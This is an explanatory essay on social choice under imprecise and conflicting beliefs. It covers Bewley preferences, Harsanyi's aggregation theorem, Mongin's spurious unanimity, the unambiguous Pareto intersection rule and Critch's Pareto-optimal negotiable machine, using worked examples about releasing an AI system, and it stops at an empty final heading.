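# Collective decisions about AI under imprecise and conflicting beliefs: what robust unanimity can and cannot settle

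## What does it mean for everyone to prefer a policy when nobody knows the odds?

Social choice under uncertainty is the study of how a group should rank its options, given what each member wants and believes, when the members do not know what those options will lead to. Under the Pareto principle, the least disputed part of the theory, the group should prefer one option to another if every member does.

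The principle is easy to apply when everybody accepts the same odds, but that is rarely the case in decisions about AI. The company that built a system and the people who will live with it may want different things from a release. They may also disagree about how likely the system is to do serious harm, and many of them could honestly give only a range of probabilities. *Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) addresses the same difficulties with a hypothetical example from climate policy. The European Commission has to evaluate a policy when the French government thinks it 10 to 50 percent likely that warming reaches 4°C and the British government thinks it 40 to 60 percent likely. The paper starts from a stricter notion of agreement, in which a person's preference for one policy over another counts only if it holds at every probability that the person finds plausible.

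### Policies as bets on a state of the world

Economists distinguish risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where people have to form their own and may disagree. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, illustrate the difference with roulette, where the game fixes the probabilities, and horse racing, where bettors have to judge each horse's chances themselves. Whether a new AI system has a dangerous flaw is a case of uncertainty, like the horse race.

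The standard vocabulary comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 theory. A *state* is a full description of the uncertain facts that matter to the decision. An *act* is a policy, described by its outcome in each state. In the example used here, an AI system is either sound or flawed, which gives two states, and p is the probability that it is flawed. Any flaw is already in the system, so the choice of policy does not change p. The three possible acts are to wait, to release the system to everyone, and to release it in stages, starting with a small group of users. Two parties have a stake, the developer and the public, and each counts as a single person. The payoffs, like the probability ranges that come later, are invented for the sake of the arithmetic.

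| Policy | Developer, if sound | Developer, if flawed | Public, if sound | Public, if flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release | 10 | −40 | 4 | −96 |
| Staged release | 6 | −4 | 3 | −6 |

The entries are utilities. They record each party's *taste*, its ranking of outcomes, but contain more information than the ranking alone. *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) shows where such numbers come from with an example. If someone likes bananas best, strawberries second and coconuts least, we can give a banana a utility of 1 and a coconut a utility of 0. Now consider a gamble that yields either a banana or a coconut. The utility of a strawberry is the chance of a banana at which the person would be indifferent between the gamble and the strawberry.

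The table works the same way. For the developer, 0 is 80 percent of the way from −40 to 10, so a full release is exactly as good as waiting if the system is 80 percent likely to be sound. For the public, 0 is 96 percent of the way from −96 to 4, so the two options are equally good if that likelihood is 96 percent. Each party's scale is arbitrary, because multiplying all of that party's utilities by the same positive number, or adding a constant to them, changes none of its choices. The developer's 10 and the public's 4 are therefore not evidence that the developer gains more from a successful release.

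The expected utility of an act is the sum of its utilities in each state, each multiplied by the probability of that state. For the developer, a full release has expected utility 10(1 − p) − 40p, which simplifies to 10 − 50p. The same calculation for the other cases gives:

- Waiting: 0 for both parties.
- Release: 10 − 50p for the developer, 4 − 100p for the public.
- Staged release: 6 − 10p for the developer, 3 − 9p for the public.

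Someone with a *precise belief*, a single value of p, can rank any two of these acts by comparing two numbers. Savage proved that people whose preferences satisfy his axioms choose as if they had such a probability, even if they couldn't state it.

### Preferences that hold across a range of odds

Savage's completeness axiom requires that a person faced with any two acts either prefer one or be indifferent between them. This is a strong demand on someone who does not know the odds. A thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg illustrates the difficulty. One urn holds equal numbers of black and white balls, and another holds them in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on black from the known urn than from the unknown one, and the same goes for white. No single probability can support both choices, because black and white would each have to be less than half likely in the unknown urn.

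Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, a paper he had first circulated in 1986, gave up completeness. Hill (2016) describes how little else the model changes: it keeps all the other standard axioms and puts a set of probability distributions where expected utility theory has a single one. This *belief set* contains every distribution over the states that the person considers plausible. Write P for the belief set, u for the person's utility function and E_p for the expected value under the distribution p. In the form that Danan and colleagues use, a person has an *unambiguous preference* for act f over act g on this condition:

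**f ≿ g if and only if E_p[u(f)] ≥ E_p[u(g)] for every p in P.**

The definition requires P to be closed and convex, so it includes its own boundary and every weighted average of its members. With only two states, a single number p describes a distribution, and a belief set is an interval. Suppose the developer's interval runs from 0.01 to 0.15 and the public's from 0.05 to 0.30. The difference between the expected utilities of f and g is linear in p, so if f does at least as well as g at both ends of an interval, it does so everywhere in between. Bewley points out that this shortcut works only with two states. With three or more, the upper and lower probabilities for each state may not be enough to recover the person's preferences.

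Whether the condition says "at least as high" or "higher" makes a small difference. Bewley's theorems concern strict preference and require a strictly higher expected utility at every p. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, proved the counterpart for weak preference, which requires only "at least as high". The two versions differ only when two policies tie at some p in the range. If the public's range ran up to exactly one third, staged release (3 − 9p) would tie with waiting at the top of the range. The public would still weakly prefer staged release, but would no longer strictly prefer it in Bewley's sense.

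Preferences of this kind are incomplete because which act is better can change from one probability in the belief set to another. For the developer, the advantage of release over staged release is (10 − 50p) − (6 − 10p), or 4 − 40p. Release is therefore better by 3.6 at p = 0.01 and worse by 2 at p = 0.15. Both probabilities are plausible, so neither act is at least as good as the other throughout the belief set, and the developer has no unambiguous preference.

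This differs from indifference, because an indifferent person would switch for any small improvement. If staged release were worth 0.1 more to the developer in both states, the difference would become 3.9 − 40p, which still changes sign between p = 0.01 and p = 0.15. Only an improvement of 3.6 or more would make staged release at least as good across the developer's whole range.

The developer has to act even when the ranking is incomplete. Gilboa and colleagues read such a ranking as the preferences that a person can justify to others. On that reading, the developer could not justify full release over staged release, because a critic could cite p = 0.15, which the developer also considers plausible. An argument for staged release would meet the same objection with p = 0.01. The developer may still lean towards one option, as Danan and colleagues allow, but that leaning is not robust to the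 developer's own doubts. Bewley accepts that his theory often fails to predict a choice, and partly addresses this by assuming inertia, under which people stay with the status quo unless they prefer the alternative.

The gaps come entirely from uncertainty about the odds. Gilboa and colleagues keep completeness for acts that give the same outcome in every state, so the developer can always compare two certain outcomes. In practice, people can also hesitate because of taste, when they cannot say how bad an outcome would be. The definition above rules this out by assumption, but Nau (2007) includes imprecise utilities alongside imprecise probabilities as a way to represent incomplete preferences.

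Bewley's case that people have preferences like these rests partly on betting behaviour. Under expected utility theory, two people who disagree about a probability should be willing to bet against each other at odds between their two figures, yet most disagreements end without a bet. With belief sets, two people bet on an event only if the lowest probability that one of them allows is above the highest that the other allows. The developer and the public would not bet on the flaw, since the public's lowest figure is 0.05 and the developer's highest is 0.15. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2016) reports more direct evidence of incomplete preferences that arise from multiple probabilities over an ambiguous event. Bewley defends the axioms as rational, but grants that experiments count against several of them as descriptions of behaviour.

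### The Pareto principle under shared odds

Under the *standard Pareto principle*, society should prefer one act to another if everyone does. Mongin and Pivato divide this principle into two requirements. Pareto indifference requires society to be indifferent between two acts whenever every individual is. Strict Pareto requires society to prefer act f to act g whenever at least one person prefers f and nobody prefers g.

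These conditions look too weak to build a theory on. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, showed otherwise. Suppose that all individuals rank acts by expected utility, that society does so as well, that everyone uses the same probabilities, and that society obeys the Pareto principle. Then society's utility function u₀ must be a weighted sum of the individual ones:

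**u₀ = θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂ + … + θₙuₙ + γ**

Here the θs are *taste weights*, one for each of the n people, and γ is a constant that does not affect any ranking. Harsanyi used Pareto indifference, which yields the weighted sum but does not determine the signs of the weights. Mongin and Pivato note that strict Pareto allows everyone's weight to be positive.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give an argument for the sum that needs almost no mathematics. It compares two lotteries on a fair coin. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both a coconut, the worst fruit for each of them. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Ann has an even chance of an apple in both lotteries, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry, so both are indifferent and society must be too. Society also ranks lotteries by expected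 utility. So if the outcome where both get coconuts has value zero, the value of satisfying both people must equal the value of satisfying only Ann plus the value of satisfying only Bob. When only one person's fruit varies, strict Pareto makes society follow that person's preferences, so each person's part of the sum is their utility times some weight.

Applied to the AI system, the theorem reduces the conflict to a comparison of weighted sums of utilities. Suppose the developer and the public both settled on p = 0.05. Release would then be worth 7.5 to the developer and −1 to the public, while staged release would be worth 5.5 and 2.55. With equal weights, staged release wins by 8.05 to 6.5. If the developer's utility counts double, release wins by 14 to 13.55. The Pareto principle requires society to use some set of weights but doesn't determine which.

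Amartya Sen pressed this point against Harsanyi, who had presented the theorem as support for utilitarianism. The weights depend on the arbitrary scale of each person's utilities, and those utilities come from choices between gambles, so they may reflect attitudes to risk more than welfare. Mongin and Pivato reply that Sen's objection shows only that such utilities need not measure welfare. Further assumptions could link the two, but someone would have to defend them. So the public's −96 can be compared with the developer's −40 only after someone has made an ethical judgement about how the two scales relate.

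The shared probabilities matter even more. Suppose Ann thinks the coin is fair while Bob thinks heads is more likely than tails, and the second lottery gives Ann her apple on heads and Bob his strawberry on tails. Bob would then prefer the first lottery, which gives him his strawberry on heads, and the argument could not continue. Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that the theorem does not extend to people with different subjective probabilities. In *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)*, Baccelli and Pivato (2020) call this his most celebrated result in the field.

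### Three comparisons between three policies

The developer and the public have partly overlapping ranges of probabilities rather than a single shared probability, so the natural step is to ask for robust unanimity. Under the *unambiguous Pareto principle* of Danan and colleagues, society should prefer f to g if everyone unambiguously prefers f to g. This requirement also limits which probabilities society may use. With three policies, there are three pairs to check.

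The developer and the public both prefer staged release to waiting at every value of p they find plausible. Waiting is worth 0 in every state, so staged release is better whenever its expected utility is positive. For the developer, that utility is 6 − 10p, which falls from 5.9 at p = 0.01 to 4.5 at p = 0.15. For the public, it is 3 − 9p, which falls from 2.55 at p = 0.05 to 0.3 at p = 0.30. The public's margin is small at p = 0.30, and the agreement would disappear if the public also found probabilities above one third plausible.

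The developer's 10 − 50p ranges from 9.5 down to 2.5, so the developer unambiguously prefers release to waiting. The public's 4 − 100p ranges from −1 down to −26, so the public unambiguously prefers waiting. Because their preferences are opposed, the principle does not apply.

The public compares 4 − 100p for release with 3 − 9p for staged release. The difference, 1 − 91p, is −3.55 at p = 0.05 and −26.3 at p = 0.30, so the public unambiguously prefers staged release. The developer's difference, 4 − 40p, changes sign at p = 0.10, so the developer has no unambiguous preference. The two are therefore not unanimous, even though neither unambiguously prefers release.

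Unanimity therefore settles one of the three comparisons. It rules out waiting, because both parties are sure that staged release is better, but it doesn't rank release against staged release.

The two failures have different remedies. The parties are far apart on whether to release or wait, and evidence would have to shift one party's whole range to bring them together. Either the public would have to come to believe that p is at most 0.04, or the developer would have to come to believe that it is at least 0.20. In the choice between full and staged release, the obstacle is the developer's uncertainty, which new evidence could resolve in either direction. If testing convinced the developer that p is at least 0.10, both parties would prefer staged release. If testing convinced the developer that p is at most 0.10 and the public's range did not change, the developer would firmly prefer full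 release while the public still preferred staged release.

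## Why can unanimous agreement mislead when beliefs differ?

The developer and the public both preferred staged release to waiting at every probability that either of them found plausible. The standard Pareto principle requires only that each person prefer the option at their own odds, and two people can meet that condition while holding odds that cannot both be right.

### Two firms that both expect to win

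Suppose two AI firms, A and B, can either sign a licensing deal or race to build the same product. The deal is worth 0 to each. In a race, the firm with the better technology wins and gets 10, and the other gets −12. Nobody knows whose technology is better, but each firm gives itself a 0.7 chance. By its own estimate, each firm expects 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 12 = 3.4 from racing. Both prefer the race, so under the standard Pareto principle society should prefer it too.

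The race is still bad for the two firms taken together. Whoever wins, their utilities sum to −2, compared with 0 under the licence. That comparison counts a unit of utility equally for both firms, but the race can't be good for both even without that assumption. A firm gains from racing, in expectation, only if its chance of winning is above 12/22, or about 0.55. The two chances add up to 1, so they can't both be above that threshold. An outsider can work this out without knowing anything about the firms' technology.

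In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) also argue that society need not endorse a unanimous choice that rests on contradictory beliefs. Their example is a duel. Two gentlemen agree to fight at dawn, although either could back down, and the loser will die. Each would most like to win and would rather call the duel off than lose, but each is confident enough of winning to turn up. It would be odd to conclude that society should want the duel because both men do.

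The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin coined the term *spurious unanimity* for this kind of agreement. The two firms disagree about both who should win and who will win. These disagreements cancel out, so the firms appear to share a preference.

*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) gives a general recipe for such cases. It requires two people who rank two outcomes in opposite ways, and an event that one thinks more likely than not and the other thinks less likely than not. An act can then give each person their preferred outcome in the case they consider likelier, and both will prefer it to the act with the outcomes switched.

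Mongin shows that in Savage's theory any difference in probabilities, however small, is enough to produce misleading agreement. Suppose one person gives an event a probability of 0.60 and another gives it 0.55, so both think it more likely than not. Now add a ten-sided die that both trust. The probability that the event happens and the die does not show a one is 0.54 for the first person and 0.495 for the second. These estimates are on opposite sides of one half, so the recipe for misleading agreement can be applied to this combined event.

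### The impossibility theorem

Even a society willing to accept some bad bets cannot respect every unanimous preference and still give weight to everyone. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved an early version of this result in 1979, for groups that combine their members' beliefs separately from their values. Mongin's 1995 theorem covers the case where both the people and the society satisfy Savage's axioms.

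Suppose that people have precise beliefs, that some of these beliefs differ, and that tastes are diverse enough for one person's utility to vary while everyone else's stays fixed. If society maximises expected utility and obeys the standard Pareto principle, it must give zero weight to the tastes of everyone whose beliefs differ from its own. If no two people hold the same belief, only one person's tastes can have any weight.

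This conclusion does not follow from the AI race alone. Society could adopt firm A's belief and weight A's utility at 0.9 and B's at 0.1. At A's odds, the race is worth 3.4 to A and −5.4 to B, so society values it at 0.9 × 3.4 − 0.1 × 5.4 = 2.52 and prefers the race, just as the firms do.

But a side bet could add 1 to B's utility if B has the better technology, subtract 1 if A does, and give A a sure gain of 0.01. Firm B expects to gain 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and firm A gains whatever happens, so both firms want the bet. Under A's odds, which society uses, B's expected loss is 0.4. The bet's value to society is therefore 0.9 × 0.01 − 0.1 × 0.4 = −0.031, so society rejects it.

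The same construction works against anyone who has a positive weight and a belief that differs from society's:

1. Pick an event to which person i gives a higher probability than society does. Write pᵢ for the person's probability and p₀ for society's. (If the person's probability is lower, use the opposite event.)
2. Choose a number t between p₀ and pᵢ, and offer the person a bet that pays 1 − t if the event happens and costs t if it does not. At any probability p, the bet is worth p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t.
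3. The person values the bet at pᵢ − t, which is positive. At society's odds it is worth p₀ − t, which is negative.
4. Give everybody else a sure gain that is too small to outweigh the loss that society expects for person i.

Everyone then prefers the bet, and society rejects it. To avoid this, society has to give person i a weight of zero or adopt person i's belief. It cannot adopt two different beliefs, so two people who disagree about the odds cannot both have nonzero weight. The argument also relies on society's utility being a weighted sum of individual utilities. This follows from Harsanyi's theorem, because everyone accepts the same odds for gambles on coins and dice.

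Mongin distinguishes two versions of the result. If the Pareto principle covers only cases where everyone has a strict preference, there must be some form of dictator, whose probabilities or utilities become society's. The strong version of the principle adds Pareto indifference and strict Pareto, which gives everyone a positive weight, and no social preference can then satisfy all the conditions.

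The difficulty remains when each person has a range of probabilities instead of a single one. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) traces the impossibility theorems for such ambiguous beliefs to the same problem, in which people's disagreements about probabilities and about values cancel out and produce agreement.

According to Mongin, most writers would resolve the conflict by giving up the Pareto principle rather than letting society's preferences break the axioms of rational choice. He points out that this choice needs its own defence, because even if expected utility is the right standard for an individual, it still has to be shown that a society should follow it. He therefore looked for an objection to the Pareto principle that did not depend on the theorem.

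### Do conflicting reasons bind society?

Mongin imagines an observer, such as a policymaker, who has to rank options on society's behalf and should have reasons for the ranking. A preference alone is not a reason, because it may be only a taste, and tastes alone do not oblige anyone to do anything. The observer also may not invent reasons, since the Pareto principle is supposed to build society's view entirely from its members' views. The observer must therefore rely on people's reasons for their preferences. If those reasons conflict, the observer has no rule for choosing between them and so is not obliged to adopt either the common preference or its opposite.

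Mongin's main example is a bridge between a poor country with old traditions and a fast-growing neighbour. One group in the poor country wants the bridge because it expects an influx of foreign goods and people to end a way of life it considers backward. The rest of the population treasure that way of life, but they also want the bridge because they expect only a little extra traffic and some convenience for the poor. An international organisation will pay for the bridge as soon as the people agree. Mongin thinks their agreement gives the organisation no case for building it. Neither group is irrational, and both can explain their preference, but each is counting on an outcome that the other considers unlikely.

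Mongin considers respecting unanimity only when people agree on both the probabilities and the utilities behind their choice. He finds that this restriction avoids the impossibility theorem, but he rejects the restriction because people can agree on a probability and all be wrong in a way that an observer can detect.

He shows this with an urn in which one ball in ten is white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer asks them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even, which means zero or two. Suppose both have drawn white. Each thinks the other probably drew black, so each gives "even" a probability of only 0.1. The observer knows that only someone who had drawn a white ball would give such a low figure, and can therefore be certain that both balls were white and the number is even. It would be a mistake for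 the observer to adopt the unanimous opinion that "even" is unlikely.

The urn example shows a different weakness in unanimous agreement from the bridge example. The two people's reasons don't conflict, but they have private information that they haven't shared. Once they hear each other's answers, both can work out what happened, and the observer should accept their new agreement. The parties should therefore at least compare what they know before anyone relies on their consensus about the odds.

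Mongin extends his argument to cases without any uncertainty, where it seems weaker to me than it does for the bridge.

Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group welcomes the first effect and dislikes the second, the other group has the opposite tastes, and both support the bridge on balance. Mongin holds that the observer is still free to disagree. But both groups will get what they expect, and each will be better off by its own standards. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, explain why this case differs from agreement based on conflicting beliefs. People commonly accept trade based on different tastes, because tastes cannot be wrong, whereas trade based on incompatible beliefs may indicate that at least one party is mistaken.

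### Agreement without shared reasons

A defender of the standard principle can answer that people are entitled to judge their own prospects, and that the two firms are staking their own money. An official who blocks the race because the firms are overconfident overrides their judgement with another that may also be mistaken.

Mongin discusses a political form of this reply, which holds that whatever citizens unanimously decide on should be done. He accepts that this principle of democratic sovereignty has force, but says that it concerns decisions rather than preferences. Voters might, for strategic reasons, unanimously elect a candidate whom many of them do not prefer, and the result would still be legitimate. The same distinction applies to the race. Respect for the firms' judgement may be a good reason to let them race, at least if nobody else stands to lose, but it doesn't follow that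 society should rank the race above the deal. If the public also stands to lose, the firms' right to take their own risks doesn't entitle them to impose risks on others.

The charge of paternalism is also weaker here than it first appears, because the official does not need a better estimate of who will win. The race is bad for at least one firm whatever each firm's chance of winning. The official does need an accurate view of the payoffs. Suppose firm B's loss from being beaten were 5 instead of 12. B would then gain from racing whenever its chance of winning was above one third, and A would still need a chance above 0.55. If A's true chance were 0.6, the race would be good for both. Each firm could still put its own chance of winning at 0.7, but their agreement would no longer depend on these conflicting beliefs. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler build their restricted principle on this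 difference, by requiring some shared belief that would justify everyone's preference.

Constitutional lawyers offer a more practical defence. They call an agreement *incompletely theorized* when people settle what to do but leave open their dispute about why. Such agreements helped make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. They suit cases where the theoretical dispute looks intractable and the practical problem is urgent, and some scholars of AI policy believe their field is in that position. For instance, people who worry about present harms from AI and people who worry about far more advanced systems could both support more caution in publishing research that others might misuse. The first group would be concerned about criminals and disinformation, and the second about the long-term danger of developing advanced AI in the open.

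By Mongin's definition this agreement is spurious, since the two groups have different reasons. However, his argument depends on those reasons conflicting. Here both worries could be justified at once, and neither group benefits from the other being wrong. Swapping the parties' beliefs shows the difference. If firm B adopted firm A's view of the race, it would expect −5.4 and sign the licensing deal. If the traditionalists adopted the modernisers' forecast, they would oppose the bridge. But if the group focused on present harms became convinced of the long-term danger as well, it would have one more reason for caution. Mongin's case against unanimity is therefore persuasive for the race and the bridge, but not for every agreement between people with different beliefs.

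People who set their reasons aside cannot easily tell which kind of agreement they have. An incompletely theorized agreement can be brittle because the parties never establish when one of them would withdraw. It can also end a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. To guard against these problems, the parties must discuss their dispute long enough to learn whether each would still support the policy if the other were right, but they don't have to resolve it.

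### A machine that serves two owners

Suppose instead that two parties accept the standard principle in full and build a machine to act for both. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what such a machine would have to do. The parties could be companies, states or a couple with a domestic robot. They have different utility functions and beliefs about how the world works, and they choose the machine's policy before it makes any observations. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if every policy that is better for one party is worse for the other, as each judges by their own beliefs.

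In Critch's example, a robot has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 percent sure that it will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. They could split the cake and get 20 each, or they could tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27 from the second policy, so both prefer it.

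A robot that maximised a fixed weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities could not carry out this policy. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot splits the cake whatever its colour. Above two thirds it always gives Alice everything, and below one third it always gives Bob everything. At exactly one third or two thirds, the robot can choose between tied options, but Critch shows that either Alice or Bob still does worse than under the colour policy.

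Critch proved that a Pareto optimal machine must instead choose, at each step, the action that maximises

**w₁ · P₁(o) · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · P₂(o) · E₂[U₂]**

Here w₁ and w₂ are the players' starting weights. P₁(o) and P₂(o) are the probabilities each player assigned to everything the machine has observed so far, given its actions. E₁[U₁] and E₂[U₂] are the players' expected utilities, each calculated from that player's own beliefs after the same observations. The machine's priorities therefore shift towards the player whose beliefs better predicted its observations.

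Critch's proof starts from the fact that the machine can choose at random between policies, so the pairs of expected utilities it can achieve form a convex set. Any policy on the outer edge of that set maximises a weighted sum of the two players' expected utilities, for some fixed pair of weights. Critch then notes that this sum is also the expected utility of a single imaginary agent. This agent believes that a weighted coin toss has settled which player has both the true account of the world and the right utility function. It updates its beliefs about the coin by Bayes' rule, which produces the shifting weights.

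For example, suppose the developer and the public jointly own a machine that will run safety tests before deciding on a release. The developer thinks each test has a 0.1 chance of raising an alarm, and the public thinks the chance is 0.4. Both treat the tests as independent, and they start with equal weights. After one alarm, the developer's weight is proportional to 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and the public's to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights become 0.2 and 0.8.

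| What the machine has observed | Developer's weight | Public's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One alarm | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Two alarms | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| One quiet test | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Two quiet tests | 0.69 | 0.31 |

Before the first test, the developer expects to end up with a weight of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56. The public expects to end up with 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8, which is also 0.56. Both expect to gain influence, even though the test can only transfer influence from one to the other.

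The update therefore settles a bet in which each party gives up influence in the case it considers less likely in exchange for influence in the case it considers more likely. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) compares it to a 100-dollar bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The answer affects nothing else the two people will do, but it determines whom the person holding the money should pay. The machine's policy is not Pareto optimal as long as the machine could still arrange another bet that both parties would welcome.

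The cake bet has the same form as the AI race. Splitting the cake gives Alice and Bob a total of 40, while the bet gives them a total of 30 whatever the colour. A machine that served firms A and B in this way would choose the race over the licensing deal, whatever their starting weights, because each firm expects 3.4 from the race. Critch's theorem shows what a machine must do to respect each player's own expectations, but it assumes that those expectations are the right measure of a policy, so it does not answer Mongin's objection.

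The machine also avoids the impossibility theorem, but only by dropping Mongin's assumption that society has a single utility function that stays the same whatever the facts turn out to be. It lets evidence about the facts change how much weight each party's utility gets. Critch acknowledges that mixing "is" and "ought" like this often counts as an error. An alarm is evidence that the public was right about the tests, but it is hard to see why it should also be evidence that the public's tastes deserve four times the weight of the developer's. The only justification for this reweighting is that both parties agreed to it in advance.

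The principals may regret this later. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested a simple version of the machine in a small grid world. One principal wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeeded. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move failed with probability 0.2. In a world where moves always succeeded, the machine first headed for goal 2. Each success multiplied the odds in favour of the first principal by 1/0.8, or 1.25. After eight successes, which multiplied the odds by about six, the machine turned towards goal 1. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed. The first principal had considered this impossible, so their weight fell permanently to zero.

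Desai and colleagues also used 100 simulated runs from each point to estimate how much reward the second principal, which lost, would expect. Its expected reward stayed high until the machine changed direction, and then fell sharply. They ran this test because a losing party may be tempted to end the cooperation. The result confirms that the machine behaves as the theorem predicts, but a grid world with two programmed principals cannot show whether real companies or governments would stay in the agreement. Critch and Russell see the same difficulty in contracts, which they expect to settle bets implicitly whenever the parties have different beliefs. They suggest that making the bets explicit might help negotiations, provided that the parties still honour the contract once somebody has lost.

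The theorem also assumes that the players know each other's beliefs and do not want to revise their own in response. The two people at Mongin's urn would not meet this condition until they had compared their answers. Critch lists further gaps, including the players' incentive to misreport their beliefs to gain more control. Pareto optimality is a weak requirement by itself, since a machine that served only player 1 would satisfy it.

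Finally, the update needs a single probability from each party. If the developer could say only that the chance of an alarm was between 0.1 and 0.3, one alarm would put the developer's weight anywhere from 0.20 to 0.43, and the formula gives no way to choose within that range.

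## What follows if society must respect every agreement that survives uncertainty?

The unambiguous Pareto principle tightly limits what society may believe, even though it settled only one of the three comparisons between waiting, release and staged release. The limits come from applying it to every pair of acts that anyone could describe, including side bets like those that produced the impossibility theorem.

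### The intersection rule

Danan and colleagues worked out these limits. They assume that society's preferences have the same form as an individual's, with a utility function u₀ and a belief set P₀. They also assume *taste diversity*, which means that for each person there are two outcomes that only that person is not indifferent between.

The developer and the public meet this condition. A successful staged release is worth 6 to the developer and 3 to the public. A lottery with a 75 percent chance of a successful full release, and otherwise the outcome of waiting, is worth 7.5 to the developer and 3 to the public, so only the developer has a preference between the two. If the lottery's chance of success falls to 60 percent, it is worth 6 to the developer and 2.4 to the public, so only the public has a preference. *Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025) describes taste diversity as very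 restrictive because it excludes groups in which two people have identical or exactly opposed tastes.

Under taste diversity, society satisfies the unambiguous Pareto principle if and only if there are taste weights θ₁, …, θₙ, none of them negative and not all of them zero, and a constant γ, such that:

**u₀ = θ₁u₁ + … + θₙuₙ + γ, and P₀ lies inside Pᵢ for every person i with θᵢ > 0.**

Society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. Its beliefs must follow an intersection rule, under which society may treat a probability distribution as plausible only if everyone whose utility counts in that sum also finds it plausible.

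In the climate example, the French range is 10 to 50 percent and the British range is 40 to 60 percent. A European Commission that gives weight to both governments may therefore use only probabilities from 40 to 50 percent. It does not have to use all of them, and could settle on a single figure such as 45 percent.

Belief sets that share at least one distribution are *compatible*. Danan and colleagues expect compatible beliefs when people have seen different but consistent evidence, or when they all start from a model that none of them fully trusts. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* points out that the theorem is more encouraging than the older results for precise beliefs, which let everyone's tastes count only when everyone holds the same belief. Under the theorem, people's belief sets need only have one distribution in common.

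If the members have no probability in common, society has to give somebody a weight of zero. This would happen in the climate example if the French range stopped at 30 percent. In larger groups it can happen even when any two members have compatible beliefs. Suppose that three advisers consider three possibilities: an AI system is sound, it has a flaw that testing will catch, or it has a flaw that testing will miss. The first adviser is certain that the system is not sound, the second that it has no catchable flaw, and the third that it has no hidden flaw. Each is otherwise open to any probabilities. Any two of them could agree on the one possibility that neither rules out, but the three together rule out every possibility. This cannot happen with only two possibilities, because each adviser's beliefs then form an interval, and intervals that overlap in pairs always have a point in common.

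### Why society must stay within everyone's range

One such side bet shows why the rule follows. Suppose society considered p = 0.20 plausible in the AI example, although the developer's range stops at 0.15. A bet that doesn't affect the public gives the developer 0.175 units of utility if the system is sound and takes away 0.825 if it is flawed. Its expected utility is 0.175 − p, which is positive throughout the developer's range, so the principle requires society to accept the bet. At p = 0.20, however, the bet has an expected loss of 0.025, so a society that cares at all about the developer has to drop 0.20 from its belief set.

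The proof by Danan and colleagues extends this conclusion to any finite number of states and people. One direction is simple. Suppose that society follows the rule and that everyone unambiguously prefers f to g. Any distribution in society's belief set also belongs to the belief set of each person with positive weight, so under that distribution each of these people expects at least as much from f as from g. Multiplying these comparisons by the taste weights and adding them up shows that society also expects at least as much from f.

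The other direction starts from the principle and derives the rule:

1. Consider acts that give the same outcome in every state. Beliefs make no difference to their value, so the principle reduces to the standard Pareto principle, and Harsanyi's theorem gives u₀ = θ₁u₁ + … + θₙuₙ + γ. Taste diversity ensures that only one set of weights fits.

2. Pick any distribution p₀ in society's belief set. Then each person i has some distribution pᵢ in their own belief set such that, for every state s and outcome x,

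   **p₀(s)u₀(x) = θ₁p₁(s)u₁(x) + … + θₙpₙ(s)uₙ(x) + c(s).**

   The term c(s) may vary with the state but not with the outcome, so it never affects a comparison between acts.

3. Take two outcomes x and y, write the equation for each, and subtract. Replacing u₀ with the weighted sum from the first step leaves

   **Σᵢ θᵢ (p₀(s) − pᵢ(s)) (uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)) = 0.**

4. Choose a person with positive weight, and let x and y be the two outcomes that only this person ranks strictly. Everyone else's term is zero, so this person's term must be zero as well. Neither the weight nor the difference in utility is zero, which leaves p₀(s) = pᵢ(s). This holds in every state, so p₀ is one of the distributions that the person considers plausible.

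The second, more difficult step treats each distribution in a person's belief set as a test, which f passes against g if f has at least as much expected utility under that distribution. The principle requires any f that passes everybody's tests to pass society's tests too. A separation argument from convex geometry then shows that each of society's tests must be a weighted sum of individual tests, since otherwise some f would pass every individual test against some g but fail that test of society's. Several tests from one person merge into a single one because that person's belief set contains all its own weighted averages. The weights must be the θs from the first step. Each person's probabilities sum to 1, so adding up the equation over all the states gives another weighted sum for u₀, and taste diversity allows only one.

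### A shared range for the release decision

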